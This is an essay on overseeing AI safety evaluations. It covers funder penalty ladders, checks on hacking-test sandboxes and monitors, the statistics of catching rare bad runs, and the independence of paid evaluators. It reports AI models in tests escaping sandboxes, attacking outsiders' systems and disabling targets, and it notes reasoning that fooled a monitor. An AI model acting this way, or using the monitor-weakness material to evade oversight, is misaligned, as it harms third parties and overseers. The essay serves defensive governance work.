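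Any limit should also apply to the funder. Under the DSIT agreement, the grantee owns everything the project produces, but the government has a permanent licence to reproduce, publish and sub-license all of it in support of other projects. That licence needs an exception for models trained to deceive.

#### Money for compliance

> The budget has a separate line for security, monitoring and safety training. You may not move this money to other costs without our agreement, and no limit on overheads applies to it.

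Ordinary budget rules can hinder safety work. DSIT doesn't normally pay for training because it expects teams to have the necessary skills already, though applicants can request dedicated hardware for security or safety reasons. The Foresight Institute limits overheads to 10% of direct research costs. For Project C, the hacking test in the earlier examples, that limit would be £8,000 (10% of £80,000). If the £10,000 security check counted as an overhead, the grantee couldn't charge all of it.

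A separate budget line for security means either a larger grant or less research. If security costs less than budgeted, the grantee may also be unable to spend the remainder on other work without approval, so the funder should agree quickly to reasonable requests to move it.

### A ladder of responses

A funder needs milder responses to a breach than ending the grant. Without them, it will probably ignore most breaches, because few are serious enough to justify termination. Pasachoff (2014), in *Agency Enforcement of Spending Clause Statutes*, describes the options open to US agencies. They usually start with advice and informal negotiation. Some can then make a written compliance agreement. They can also recover misspent money, or label a grantee "high risk" and require more frequent reports. If that fails, they can withhold some or all of the funding.

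A version for AI safety grants could look like this:

| Response | When to use it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective plan | An honest lapse, such as an incomplete access list | The grantee proposes a fix and a date, and the funder checks the result |
| Special conditions | The same lapse again, or a missed date | The funder asks for more frequent reports or approves each new test |
| Withheld payment | The grantee could have fixed the problem but hasn't | The funder pays once it has evidence of the fix |
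| Suspension of the grant | The problem continues, or the funder suspects concealment | All work stops while someone outside the programme team investigates |
| Termination and clawback | Proven concealment, deliberate misuse, or refusal to fix a serious danger | The grant ends and the grantee repays some or all of it |

A safety pause isn't on this ladder because it isn't a punishment. If a team forgets to disconnect a machine from the internet, the work should stop immediately, but the grantee may then need only a corrective plan. DSIT's rule giving grantees a reasonable time to fix a default works well for a late report, but it works for an open internet connection only if the funder can halt the work in the meantime.

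Withholding payment can make a project more dangerous, because a small nonprofit may then stop paying the person who secures its machines. The funder should keep paying for security while it withholds the rest. Before ending a grant, it should settle who will secure or delete the models.

### Why a threat that nobody carries out fails

US agencies have most of these powers but seldom use the strongest ones for serious failures in the work itself. FAS repeats a finding that agencies recover money over procedural faults but "almost never withhold federal funds" when grantees break the substantive requirements of a grant. As early as 1971, ACUS, an official body that recommends improvements to US agencies' procedures, noted that agencies often had difficulty enforcing grant standards.

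Pasachoff gives the usual reasons funders are reluctant to cut off grants. Doing so may hurt the people the grant was meant to help. Grant offices exist to give money away and have few staff for taking it back. Politicians defend grantees in their own areas, and federal agencies hesitate to overrule states. Most of this evidence concerns grants to state and local governments, so the political reasons apply less to AI safety, but the others probably still apply. A programme officer who chose a team, and knows of only two others that could do the work, will be reluctant to end its grant.

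Agencies enforce financial rules more readily, and in the later article Pasachoff says this is largely because enforcing them takes less money and effort. The grantee pays the auditor who finds the fault, hardly anyone will defend misspent public money, and a missing receipt is much easier to prove than a job done badly.

Grantees respond to what agencies enforce. Pasachoff cites research on the US food stamp programme. The federal government penalised states with high error rates, but wrongly refusing an applicant didn't count as an error. States then adopted checks that made it harder for low-paid working families to get help. An AI safety funder that penalises late invoices but ignores late incident reports can expect grantees to put the invoices first.

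The less often a funder imposes the penalty, the higher the chance of detection has to be to deter cheating. In the earlier example, a 10% chance was enough to deter a grantee, provided the funder always imposed the penalty. If the funder penalizes only one detected violation in five, the chance of detection has to be 50%. If it penalizes one in ten, it has to detect every violation, and if it penalizes fewer than that, no amount of inspection is enough.

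Cutting off funding can work when agencies do it. In the late 1960s the federal government withdrew money from many Southern school districts that refused to desegregate. Pasachoff reports wide agreement that these cuts, along with the threat of more, helped end segregation there. Pasachoff also argues that cutting off one grantee can persuade others that the agency is serious. FAS proposes cutting off funding for repeated or egregious breaches of terms on the use of AI.

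A funder can make its threats more believable by keeping most of them small. Withholding one month's payment until an overdue safety report arrives is proportionate, and a funder that pays in arrears can do it without having to recover money it has already paid. The agreement can make this automatic, so the programme officer doesn't have to raise a dispute. Someone outside the programme team should decide on heavier penalties, and anyone who waives a penalty should record the reason, which also lets the funder count how often it waives its own rules.

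### Which failures to punish

Punishment is appropriate for concealment, which is deliberate, but punishing honest errors can discourage people from reporting their own mistakes.

Suppose a grantee discovers that a test machine was online for a week. Reporting it triggers a pause that costs the grantee £15,000. If the grantee says nothing, the funder has a 20% chance of finding out, in which case the grantee pays for the pause plus £80,000 for concealment. Staying silent has an expected cost of 20% of £95,000, or £19,000, so reporting is cheaper.

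If the funder also fines grantees £10,000 for the original mistake, reporting costs £25,000 and silence costs 20% of £105,000, or £21,000, so silence becomes cheaper. If the funder instead drops the fine and pays for the pause, reporting is embarrassing but costs the grantee nothing. Many people would report a mistake even at a loss because it is right, but the agreement shouldn't make reporting expensive.

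The DSIT agreement doesn't clearly separate the two kinds of failure. Providing materially inaccurate information is a default even if the grantee didn't know it was wrong. So is bringing DSIT into disrepute, which an employee could do by causing an accident that reaches the newspapers. The grantee would have to report that accident under one paragraph and could be in default for it under another. DSIT can choose not to act on a default, but the grantee has no guarantee of that when it decides whether to report.

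In a better agreement, the funder would promise not to withhold payment, reclaim money or end the grant because of an error that the grantee reports on time. The funder should still be able to pause the work, move the project to a higher tier or require a corrective plan, and the promise can't affect the legal rights of anyone the error harmed. It also shouldn't cover a grantee that skipped a required check or ignored an earlier warning about the same fault.

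Repeated errors should count against a grantee, particularly when it never completed the last corrective plan. Otherwise, careless groups could escape the consequences by confessing every time. But if every reported error lowers a group's chance of another grant, a promise of leniency gives it little reason to report, because the next grant may matter more than this one. When the funder rates a group's capacity for a new project, it can give weight to how quickly the group reported its mistakes and whether it fixed them, and treat a first honest error as neutral. A hazardous project that has reported no near misses in two years may be very well run, but the funder should check its logs before giving it credit for that.

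## Checking an evaluator's test environment and logs

A client whose agreement lets it inspect an evaluator's test machines still needs to know what to look for. The most detailed public list is in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), which sets out practices for every organisation that tests the company's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic says it follows the same practices, and it restarted outside hacking tests once they were in place.

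Hacking tests need stricter rules than most tests because they reward a model for persisting and working around obstacles, and because evaluators run them many thousands of times.

### A belief that nobody tested

According to Anthropic, neither it nor Irregular, its contracted evaluator, knew that the test machines were online, and Claude's prompt wrongly stated that they were offline. Neither company had tested that assumption.

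Having two companies involved should make such a mistake less likely, provided that neither relies on the other to check the connection. If each forgot to check one time in ten, independently of the other, both would forget only one time in a hundred. But if each skips the check because it assumes the other has done it, the second company adds no protection.

Giving each check to one named side and having the other side review the result prevents this. Anthropic's rules give most of the work to the evaluator, but the division below gives the client more of it, because the client knows the most about the new model and can switch it off. In these tests, the model usually runs on the client's computers, and the evaluator's software connects to it through an API.

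| Check | Evaluator | Client |
|---|---|---|
| Before: isolation | Tests from the machine itself that it can reach only the API, and sends the dated result | Repeats the test, and grants access to the model only after a pass |
| Before: the task | Completes it by the intended route on the same set-up | Looks at the proof |
| Before: scope | Lists the permitted targets, actions and networks, and checks that no real organisation uses the invented names | Compares the list with the prompt and with the isolation test |
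| During: monitoring | Runs a monitor that can end a run, with someone on call | Tests the monitor on planted cases, and keeps its own way to cut off the model |
| After: records | Logs the settings of every run and searches the transcripts | Checks a sample, and asks which runs used any set-up that proves faulty |

A foundation with no engineers can hire one to do the client's part of the checking. If an evaluator objects to showing the client its tasks because the client could train a model to pass them, a third party can inspect the set-up and tell the client only whether the set-up passed.

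### Before the first run

Anthropic wants hacking tests to run in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's API. The evaluator must keep the API keys (the passwords for that connection) outside the sandbox, so that a model that takes over the machine doesn't get them. The evaluator must check this setup before every evaluation, because somebody may have changed a setting since the last one. The client should accept only a check run on the machine that will run the evaluation, because a network diagram shows what the engineers meant to build, which may differ from what they built.

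The evaluator should also have the new model look for weaknesses in its own sandbox, because it may find flaws no human tester knows about, as OpenAI's agents did before they reached Hugging Face. The model first studies the configuration and then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the machine has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. This test has its own risk, and US government guidance from October, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, recommends using AI for such work only where a model that goes out of scope couldn't harm critical systems.

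Approved connections need testing too. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI closed many of the routes its models might use to reach the internet but kept some for logging, metrics and authentication. It then had AI agents look for weaknesses, and they found flaws in almost all the remaining services that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. A client should therefore ask for a list of every exception to the isolation and the test result for each.

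The evaluator should next confirm that the task can be solved. When a target is offline or a task is impossible, the model tends to look for another way to finish, which can take it outside the exercise. In two of the three incidents Anthropic reported in July, Claude started attacking outsiders after it had trouble reaching its simulated target. The UK AI Security Institute now also checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. A working task may still break during a run, as one did in January when Claude disabled its own target, so the evaluator should end any run whose target has stopped responding.

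Anthropic asks evaluators to write the scope of a test as instructions, so a prompt should say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". A claim about the environment may be wrong, and a model that relies on it may decide that a real website is fake. An instruction still applies if somebody has left the connection open. The prompt should name the permitted targets and actions as well as the network limits. Before 2026, many testers thought such instructions were unnecessary. UK AISI says it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told not to misuse the internet.

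### While the tests run

Anthropic also requires a live monitor that covers the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run goes out of scope, the monitor must alert a person and end the run. Monitoring needs to be live because searching transcripts the next morning is too late to stop strangers from installing a malicious package. Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes the same point about relying on detection after an incident in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. The Institute relied on general security monitoring in July but has since added monitoring designed for its tests.

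Irregular has pointed out that ordinary monitors flag nearly everything in a hacking test. A monitor that is given the scope of the exercise can distinguish an attack on a permitted machine from the same attack on somebody else's.

The client should be able to stop a test without the evaluator's help. Since every request to the model passes through the client's API, revoking the key immediately ends every run, whatever state the evaluator's machines are in. Both sides should try this before the first run. They also need to agree on who will be awake to do it, because tests often run overnight.

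### What reading the transcripts can find

In Anthropic's July review, six runs out of 141,006 had gone wrong. If its staff had read only a random 1% of the transcripts, about 1,410, they would have had about a 6% chance of finding at least one of the six (1 − 0.99⁶). At ten minutes per transcript, which is quick for a run that may last hundreds of steps, the reading would have taken 235 hours. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have had to read 39% of the transcripts, or about 55,000.

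Irregular says it is greatly expanding manual review, but also that there is too much material for manual review to be enough. The Record noted the tension between the two statements. On these figures, Irregular is right about the volume of material, and reading more of it at random would achieve very little.

An automated monitor can read every log, but when bad runs are rare, most of its alarms may be false. Suppose one run in 10,000 is bad, and the monitor flags 99% of bad runs and 1% of good ones. Out of 10,000 runs, it would almost certainly flag the bad one, along with about 100 good ones, so about 99% of its alarms would be false.

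That monitor would still be far better than random reading. On Anthropic's 141,006 runs, it would have flagged about 1,416 transcripts, almost the same number as in the 1% sample. The random sample had a 94% chance of missing all six bad runs, while the flagged transcripts would have had a 94% chance of including all six, for the same 235 hours of reading.

A person reviewing the monitor's alarms might not recognise a real one, because somebody who has dismissed 100 in a row will probably read the next less carefully. Raising the monitor's catch rate from 99% to 99.9% wouldn't help, since there would still be about 100 false alarms for every real one. Cutting the share of good runs it flags from 1% to 0.1% would reduce that to about 10. A client paying to improve a monitor should usually spend the money on reducing false alarms, for example by having a different monitor recheck each alarm.

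Monitoring is harder when the monitor has to stop a run in time, because it must judge every action. If a good run contains 300 actions and the monitor wrongly blocks 1% of them at random, it will interrupt 95% of good runs. To interrupt only 1% of good runs, it can wrongly block no more than about one action in 30,000. It will also tend to interrupt the runs in which the model attacks most inventively, which could make the model look weaker than it is. The evaluator should report how many runs the monitor ended and repeat those it ended by mistake.

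A claimed catch rate like 99% needs evidence. If a monitor catches all six of a client's known bad runs, its true catch rate could still be as low as 61% (at 95% confidence). To show a catch rate of at least 95%, the evaluator would have to plant about 60 bad runs and have the monitor flag every one, and showing 99% would take about 300. The planted runs also have to resemble real ones, including the kind of reasoning that fooled Anthropic's monitor when the company tested it on the Mythos 5 breach.

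### Where the money should go

Harmful runs are rare, but the open connection behind them was presumably there in every run on the affected machines, whether or not the model used it. One connection test on one of those machines could have revealed it without anybody reading a transcript. A client that can afford only one check should pay for this one.

Network logs are the next best use of money. A sealed machine needs to contact only the model's API, so any other outgoing connection should raise an alarm, and nobody has to decide whether an attack was part of the exercise. The transcript monitor comes next, with enough staff to read its alarms properly. Reading random transcripts should come last, but it still deserves a few hours because a person may notice something strange that the monitor wasn't designed to look for.

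### After the tests

The evaluator should keep a dated record of every run. SC Media's commentary says the record should include the version of the environment, the network rules in force, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, whether other clients shared the system, and where the evidence is stored. The commentary also proposes a contractual right to have past runs checked for any set-up later found to be faulty. Without these records, that check could mean months of reconstructing runs from logs that may have expired.

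The model must not be able to alter the logs. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the US guidance calls for time-stamped, tamper-resistant records that include actions the controls blocked. It also calls for people to verify the key facts of an incident, with a cross-check by AI models from a different family. A client can also compare the transcript with the network log, which the model did not write.

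Restarting after an incident requires more than a promise that the evaluator has fixed the problem. The guidance recommends rebuilding the environment from a known good version and checking that the monitors, logs and shutdown controls work. The evaluator should also show that the new controls would have caught the incident, perhaps by replaying the recorded run against them. Whoever approves the restart should write down the remaining risk.

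### The evaluator's own security

Someone who steals an evaluator's access keys can use the model even if the test machines are perfectly isolated. Evaluators are attractive targets because they may hold keys to unreleased models, or to models without their usual filters. METR (2026) describes two incidents of its own from that year. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

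In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that held a METR key for publicly available models. The server was supposed to be behind a login page, but a flaw in an app written largely by AI had silently switched the login off. An attacker took the key and over three weeks used about $600,000 in credits that the model's developer had given METR for free.

METR says it didn't notice sooner because its staff were used to enormous usage and to odd error messages, many of which meant nothing. It also wasn't paying bills that might have looked wrong, and it couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key. An AI company that gives out free credits should include limits and usage alerts, because the evaluator may be unable to add its own.

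In May, hackers probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff, seemingly for money and perhaps access to advanced models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a route to a database of unpublished test data through its public transcript viewer. The database should have held nothing sensitive, but it included some output from restricted models by mistake. An outside researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had briefly tried the same route, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw.

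METR already had a security certification (SOC 2 Type I) and a sensible scheme that sorts its data into four levels of sensitivity. But a Type I certificate covers the design of an organisation's controls on a given date, and the missing login and misplaced data were both departures from that design. A client should ask for recent evidence that the controls work, as it would for a sandbox. It could ask when the evaluator last searched its less protected databases for restricted material, and whether any keys are on personal machines.

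METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones, and made its credentials expire sooner. It also requires a security review before researchers put an application online. These are ordinary measures, which fits the findings of a 2026 study of outside access to advanced models by RUSI, a London defence and security think tank. Mreža's *Sigurnosno testiranje umjetne inteligencije postaje noćna mora* lists the main risks in that study as stolen or badly handled credentials, weak procedures for withdrawing access, and users with more permissions than they need. A client can limit some of these risks itself by issuing each key for one test, restricting it to the models that test needs, and cancelling it on the last day.

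METR increased its spending on both an outside security firm and its own staff, which a small evaluator may not be able to afford. A client that won't pay for such measures can have the most sensitive models tested on its own premises.

### No common standard yet

Anthropic's rules cover only evaluators of its own models, so a firm with four clients might have to follow four sets of rules. In August, OpenAI promised to review how it identifies higher-risk outside tests, agrees their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, credentials, monitoring, stop conditions, and how the parties notify each other of incidents. OpenAI's list is close to Anthropic's but gives more attention to incident notification.

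Irregular promised a white paper on testing practice but gave no date, and it did not appear to have published the paper by early December. As of September, the Frontier Model Forum's newest technical report was from February, before the breaches became known, and the Forum doesn't seem to have issued a standard for test environments since.

On 16 October the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing. The practices define "control incident" and "near-miss", terms that contracts can now refer to. In a control incident, an AI system takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The practices are voluntary, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably.

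TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security firm Mitiga, criticises the practices for ignoring the organisations that agents break into and for leaving out monitoring of the accounts and access tokens that agents use. Mitiga may well profit from more monitoring, but the gap matters because several of the 2026 breaches involved real credentials.

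The division of duties is still the least developed part. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop in May, two months before the breaches became public. The workshop identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. In Britain, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the Institute will work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, but it isn't seeking to make them compulsory. For now, a client that wants a particular check has to write it into the agreement.

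### When a test needs the internet

Real attackers use the internet to look up new flaws, download tools and write to people who might be fooled. Irregular argues that a sealed test of a hacking scenario can lose so much realism that it defeats its purpose. This objection is serious because a test that makes a dangerous model look weak could lead its developer to release it with too few safeguards, a risk the public would share.

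An evaluator can achieve much of the realism offline. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI has built an "offline world" of stored web pages for its agents and considers live access unnecessary for most evaluation. The Institute's agents needed the internet only to download tools, and an evaluator can put most tools on the closed network in advance. Consenting participants can play the employees whom a model tries to deceive. An offline copy can't supply anything new or unforeseen, including a website that nobody thought to save.

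Giving a model internet access during a test is easiest to justify when the result could change a decision. Suppose a developer will add stronger safeguards if a model completes half of a set of hacking tasks. If the model completes 5% in a sealed test, internet access probably won't raise its score to half. It might if the model completes 45%, so a few connected runs could be worth the risk. Running the same tasks both ways would also show how much the sealed test understates the model's abilities.

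Even a few runs need strong controls. In the Institute's July test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, there would be a 99% chance of unsanctioned actions in at least one of 20 connected runs. Clear rules and a solvable task should lower the rate considerably, but even at 2% the chance would be about one in three.

Anthropic allows access only if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope. The US guidance adds a strict list of permitted destinations, which the model can reach only through a monitored gateway. The list should also limit what the model can do at each destination, so that permission to download from a site doesn't include permission to open accounts or post there. The Institute's most serious case took place largely on GitHub, which many evaluators would have put on such a list.

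The evaluator should make the request, since it knows what the test requires, and explain why an offline copy would not be enough. The client should approve the request in writing for a stated model and number of runs, and a person should watch each run live.

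## Keeping a paid evaluator independent of its client

A company that can inspect an evaluator's machines, reject its staff and cancel its keys can prevent accidents. It could also use these powers after receiving a harsh draft report, and give security as the reason. Often it wouldn't need to, because an evaluator that fears losing the client may soften the report without being asked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this pressure among AI evaluators, who need developers' cooperation to get access to the next model. The best evidence on how to relieve this pressure comes from a study of factories.

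### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send the results to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while doing one properly cost about $800 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

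For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly chose about half of the 473 factories that qualified for an audit in two industrial regions and put them under new rules for two years. Their experiment on extra factory inspections ran at the same time.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings by visiting unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measuring the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks got $1,050 per audit,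 and the worst quarter got $700.

Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked some factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings for airborne particles just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely put within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

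Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the particle limit, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The new rules removed most of the false reporting, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when it worked under the new ones, so better auditors joining the new scheme can't explain the change.

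About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. The improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, and in fewer than 10% where it was only slightly over.

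Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the reform contributed, because every factory under the new rules got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they didn't assign it at random. They argue that each part depends on the others. An auditor with a generous fee and no back-checks can take the money without reporting accurately, and an auditor who faces back-checks but relies on factories for work will still profit from a reputation for leniency.

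The reform cost about $1,300 per factory, and the researchers very tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300. They warn that the effect might fade over a longer period, for instance if auditors and back-checkers began to collude.

### How much of this applies to AI

In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more honestly when their pay and their chance of future work no longer depended on the factory they audited. There is no obvious reason AI evaluators would be immune to that pressure. Many of them are nonprofits that care about safety and would be ashamed to invent a result, so they are likelier to run undemanding tests or soften the wording of their findings.

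The reform would be harder to carry out in AI. Gujarat's regulator had 42 audit firms to choose from in the first year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of advanced models, in a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. They put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, at 15 to 20. A random draw among evaluators who can test for biological threats might have only two or three candidates.

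A factory that skipped its audit also risked losing its electricity, whereas AI companies mostly decide for themselves when to let evaluators in. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate". Assigning an evaluator at random achieves little if the company can turn down one it dislikes.

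Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time when they need a long time to understand a client, as financial auditors do. This seems sensible for AI evaluators too, because an AI company's systems are at least as complicated as its accounts.

Back-checks should transfer better, with some changes. Two honest teams can get different results from the same AI model because they give it different prompts or tools, whereas two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings. A second team could start by rescoring a random fifth of the transcripts without seeing the first team's scores. This would catch generous scoring but not tests that were too easy. To check for those, the second team would need access to the model and time to try harder versions of a few tasks.

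Even outside AI, few people have tried anything like the Gujarat reform. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its own auditor. The researchers have since promoted their evidence to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

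Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, released FrontierMath in November 2024, a set of several hundred unpublished and extremely difficult mathematics problems written with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. The best models at the time could solve about 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch revised its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge that OpenAI had supported the work.

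Some of the mathematicians who had written problems learned about OpenAI's role only then or later. In January 2025 Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had seen most of the solutions. Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors sooner. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch was also preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see.

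Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, lower than in OpenAI's own test, but OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the two tests used different versions of the problem set. An outsider can't easily tell whether these differences or training on the problems explain the gap, and the secrecy made people less inclined to believe the innocent explanations.

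An earlier announcement would have done OpenAI little harm. The contributors could have decided whether to take part, and readers of the December result would have known that the company owned the exam. An evaluator should refuse any contract that hides who is paying, and should get written promises about how its test questions will be used.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Money matters less in METR's relationship with Anthropic. METR has said in the past that it accepts free use of companies' models but no payment from them. Free use can still be worth a lot, as METR found when an attacker ran up $600,000 of usage on one stolen key. METR also couldn't do its work inside Anthropic without the company's permission.

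The permission is unusually broad, covering Anthropic's internal systems and, for the inquiry into the hacking incidents, transcripts from outside the period of the breaches and confidential information from staff. These terms do well at preventing the company from choosing what the evaluator sees. Independence also depends on what the evaluator can do with its findings. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, Anthropic could veto publication, though it never did. Even an unused veto may influence what an evaluator writes, and outsiders can't tell whether it has.

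In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues offer a framework for examining arrangements like this. They separate the power to design a test from control of what the test needs, such as computers, funding and access to the model. They also ask on what terms the evaluator gets these resources and whether they are good enough for the purpose. An evaluator is independent if it can choose what to test, publish what it finds, continue when the next model comes out, and test aggressively without risking its access.

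By that standard METR is partly independent. It can choose its own questions and investigate them in depth. But Anthropic controls the model and the systems, the agreement for the hacking inquiry initially runs for only eight weeks, and Anthropic could withdraw any guarantee of METR's access to the next model.

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects and to three joint tests run by an international network of government AI institutes. Projects that designed their own tests but relied on others' infrastructure were at most partly independent. In the joint tests, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the network's only African member, moved from labelling data to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model.

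The study is small and relies on published documents, which may leave out some of what people did. It also treats a philanthropic grant as something the evaluator controls while the money lasts. That seems a little generous, since a nonprofit that needs a renewal may also worry about its foundation's opinion. Still, the framework adds a useful question to the usual ones about money. A client can ask its evaluator what would happen to the evaluator's work if the client withdrew access tomorrow. If the work would end, the evaluator isn't very independent, regardless of who pays its staff.

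### Proposed rules for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to examine whole AI companies, including their security and the models they use internally, as well as individual products. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Their cost figures are rough guesses.

| Level | Time and cost | What it could catch | Main independence rules |
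|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Disclosure of conflicts of interest |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Careless safety work; hand-picked favourable results | Cooling-off periods, income from several clients, disclosed terms |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment | Somebody other than the company pays; an oversight body sees the full report |
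| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Several independently chosen teams, probably with government involvement |

AAL-1 is about the best anyone does now. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels need technology that doesn't exist yet, such as reliable ways to account for all of a company's computing.

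The levels help a reader interpret a reassuring report. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust, so "we found no evidence of danger" means only that a few weeks of testing found none. An honest auditor could still miss a model that the company never mentioned.

It seems wrong that the scheme doesn't require a payer other than the company until AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues thought might be possible in early 2027 at the earliest. Paying an auditor from a separate fund needs no new technology, so a client could do it now, even for a three-week test. Brundage and colleagues seem to recognize this problem, since elsewhere they call for progress on other ways to pay auditors by the end of 2026.

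Their other independence rules come mostly from financial auditing. A lead auditor should not directly own shares in the company, and everyone else on the team should disclose theirs. People who move between an AI company and an auditor should wait out a cooling-off period before working on that company's audits. Auditors should keep audits strictly separate from other paid services, such as consulting, because a firm that helped design a company's safeguards would be auditing its own work and would have a second source of income to lose.

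Some of these rules, if applied strictly, would exclude most of the people who can do the job, because many experts have worked at an AI company and own shares they can't easily sell. Brundage and colleagues would let a recent employee do a narrow technical task on an audit, but not lead the audit.

The usual limit on income from one client has a similar problem. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An evaluator whose only clients were six AI companies paying equal fees would get about 17% from each, which is over both limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest finding other customers and raising the limit. But the limit exists for a good reason. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more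 when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

AEF-1 is a shorter standard for single evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, SecureBio, RAND and five other organisations founded in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and their pay must not depend on the result. Readers should also be able to see who did the evaluation, what it covered, and any limits on access or publication. Adan and colleagues add that evaluators need enough time and computing power, must at least be able to question the model freely, and should control the scope, methods and presentation of results.

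A client can put all of this into a contract now. If OpenAI and Epoch had followed the disclosure rule, the FrontierMath dispute would probably never have happened. But AEF-1 is a recommendation that evaluators wrote for themselves. It also applies to evaluators that already have access, so it does little for one that loses access after an unwelcome report. Several people at METR, Apollo Research and similar groups co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, and those groups would gain work if its recommendations became law. That is the kind of interest people should disclose under AEF-1, though it doesn't make the proposals wrong.

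### Six companies with a December deadline

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a voluntary one-page accord at the White House. They promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves.

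The administration met the companies again on 3 December and announced dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for internal controls, partly to stop models from getting into other systems unexpectedly |
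| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor can spend that month learning how the company works, but it can't yet know what the standards will require. Four weeks is also a short time to choose an auditor carefully, particularly if six companies are looking at once and only a few hundred specialists exist. Some may turn to large consulting firms, which have plenty of staff but may want to sell the same companies other services.

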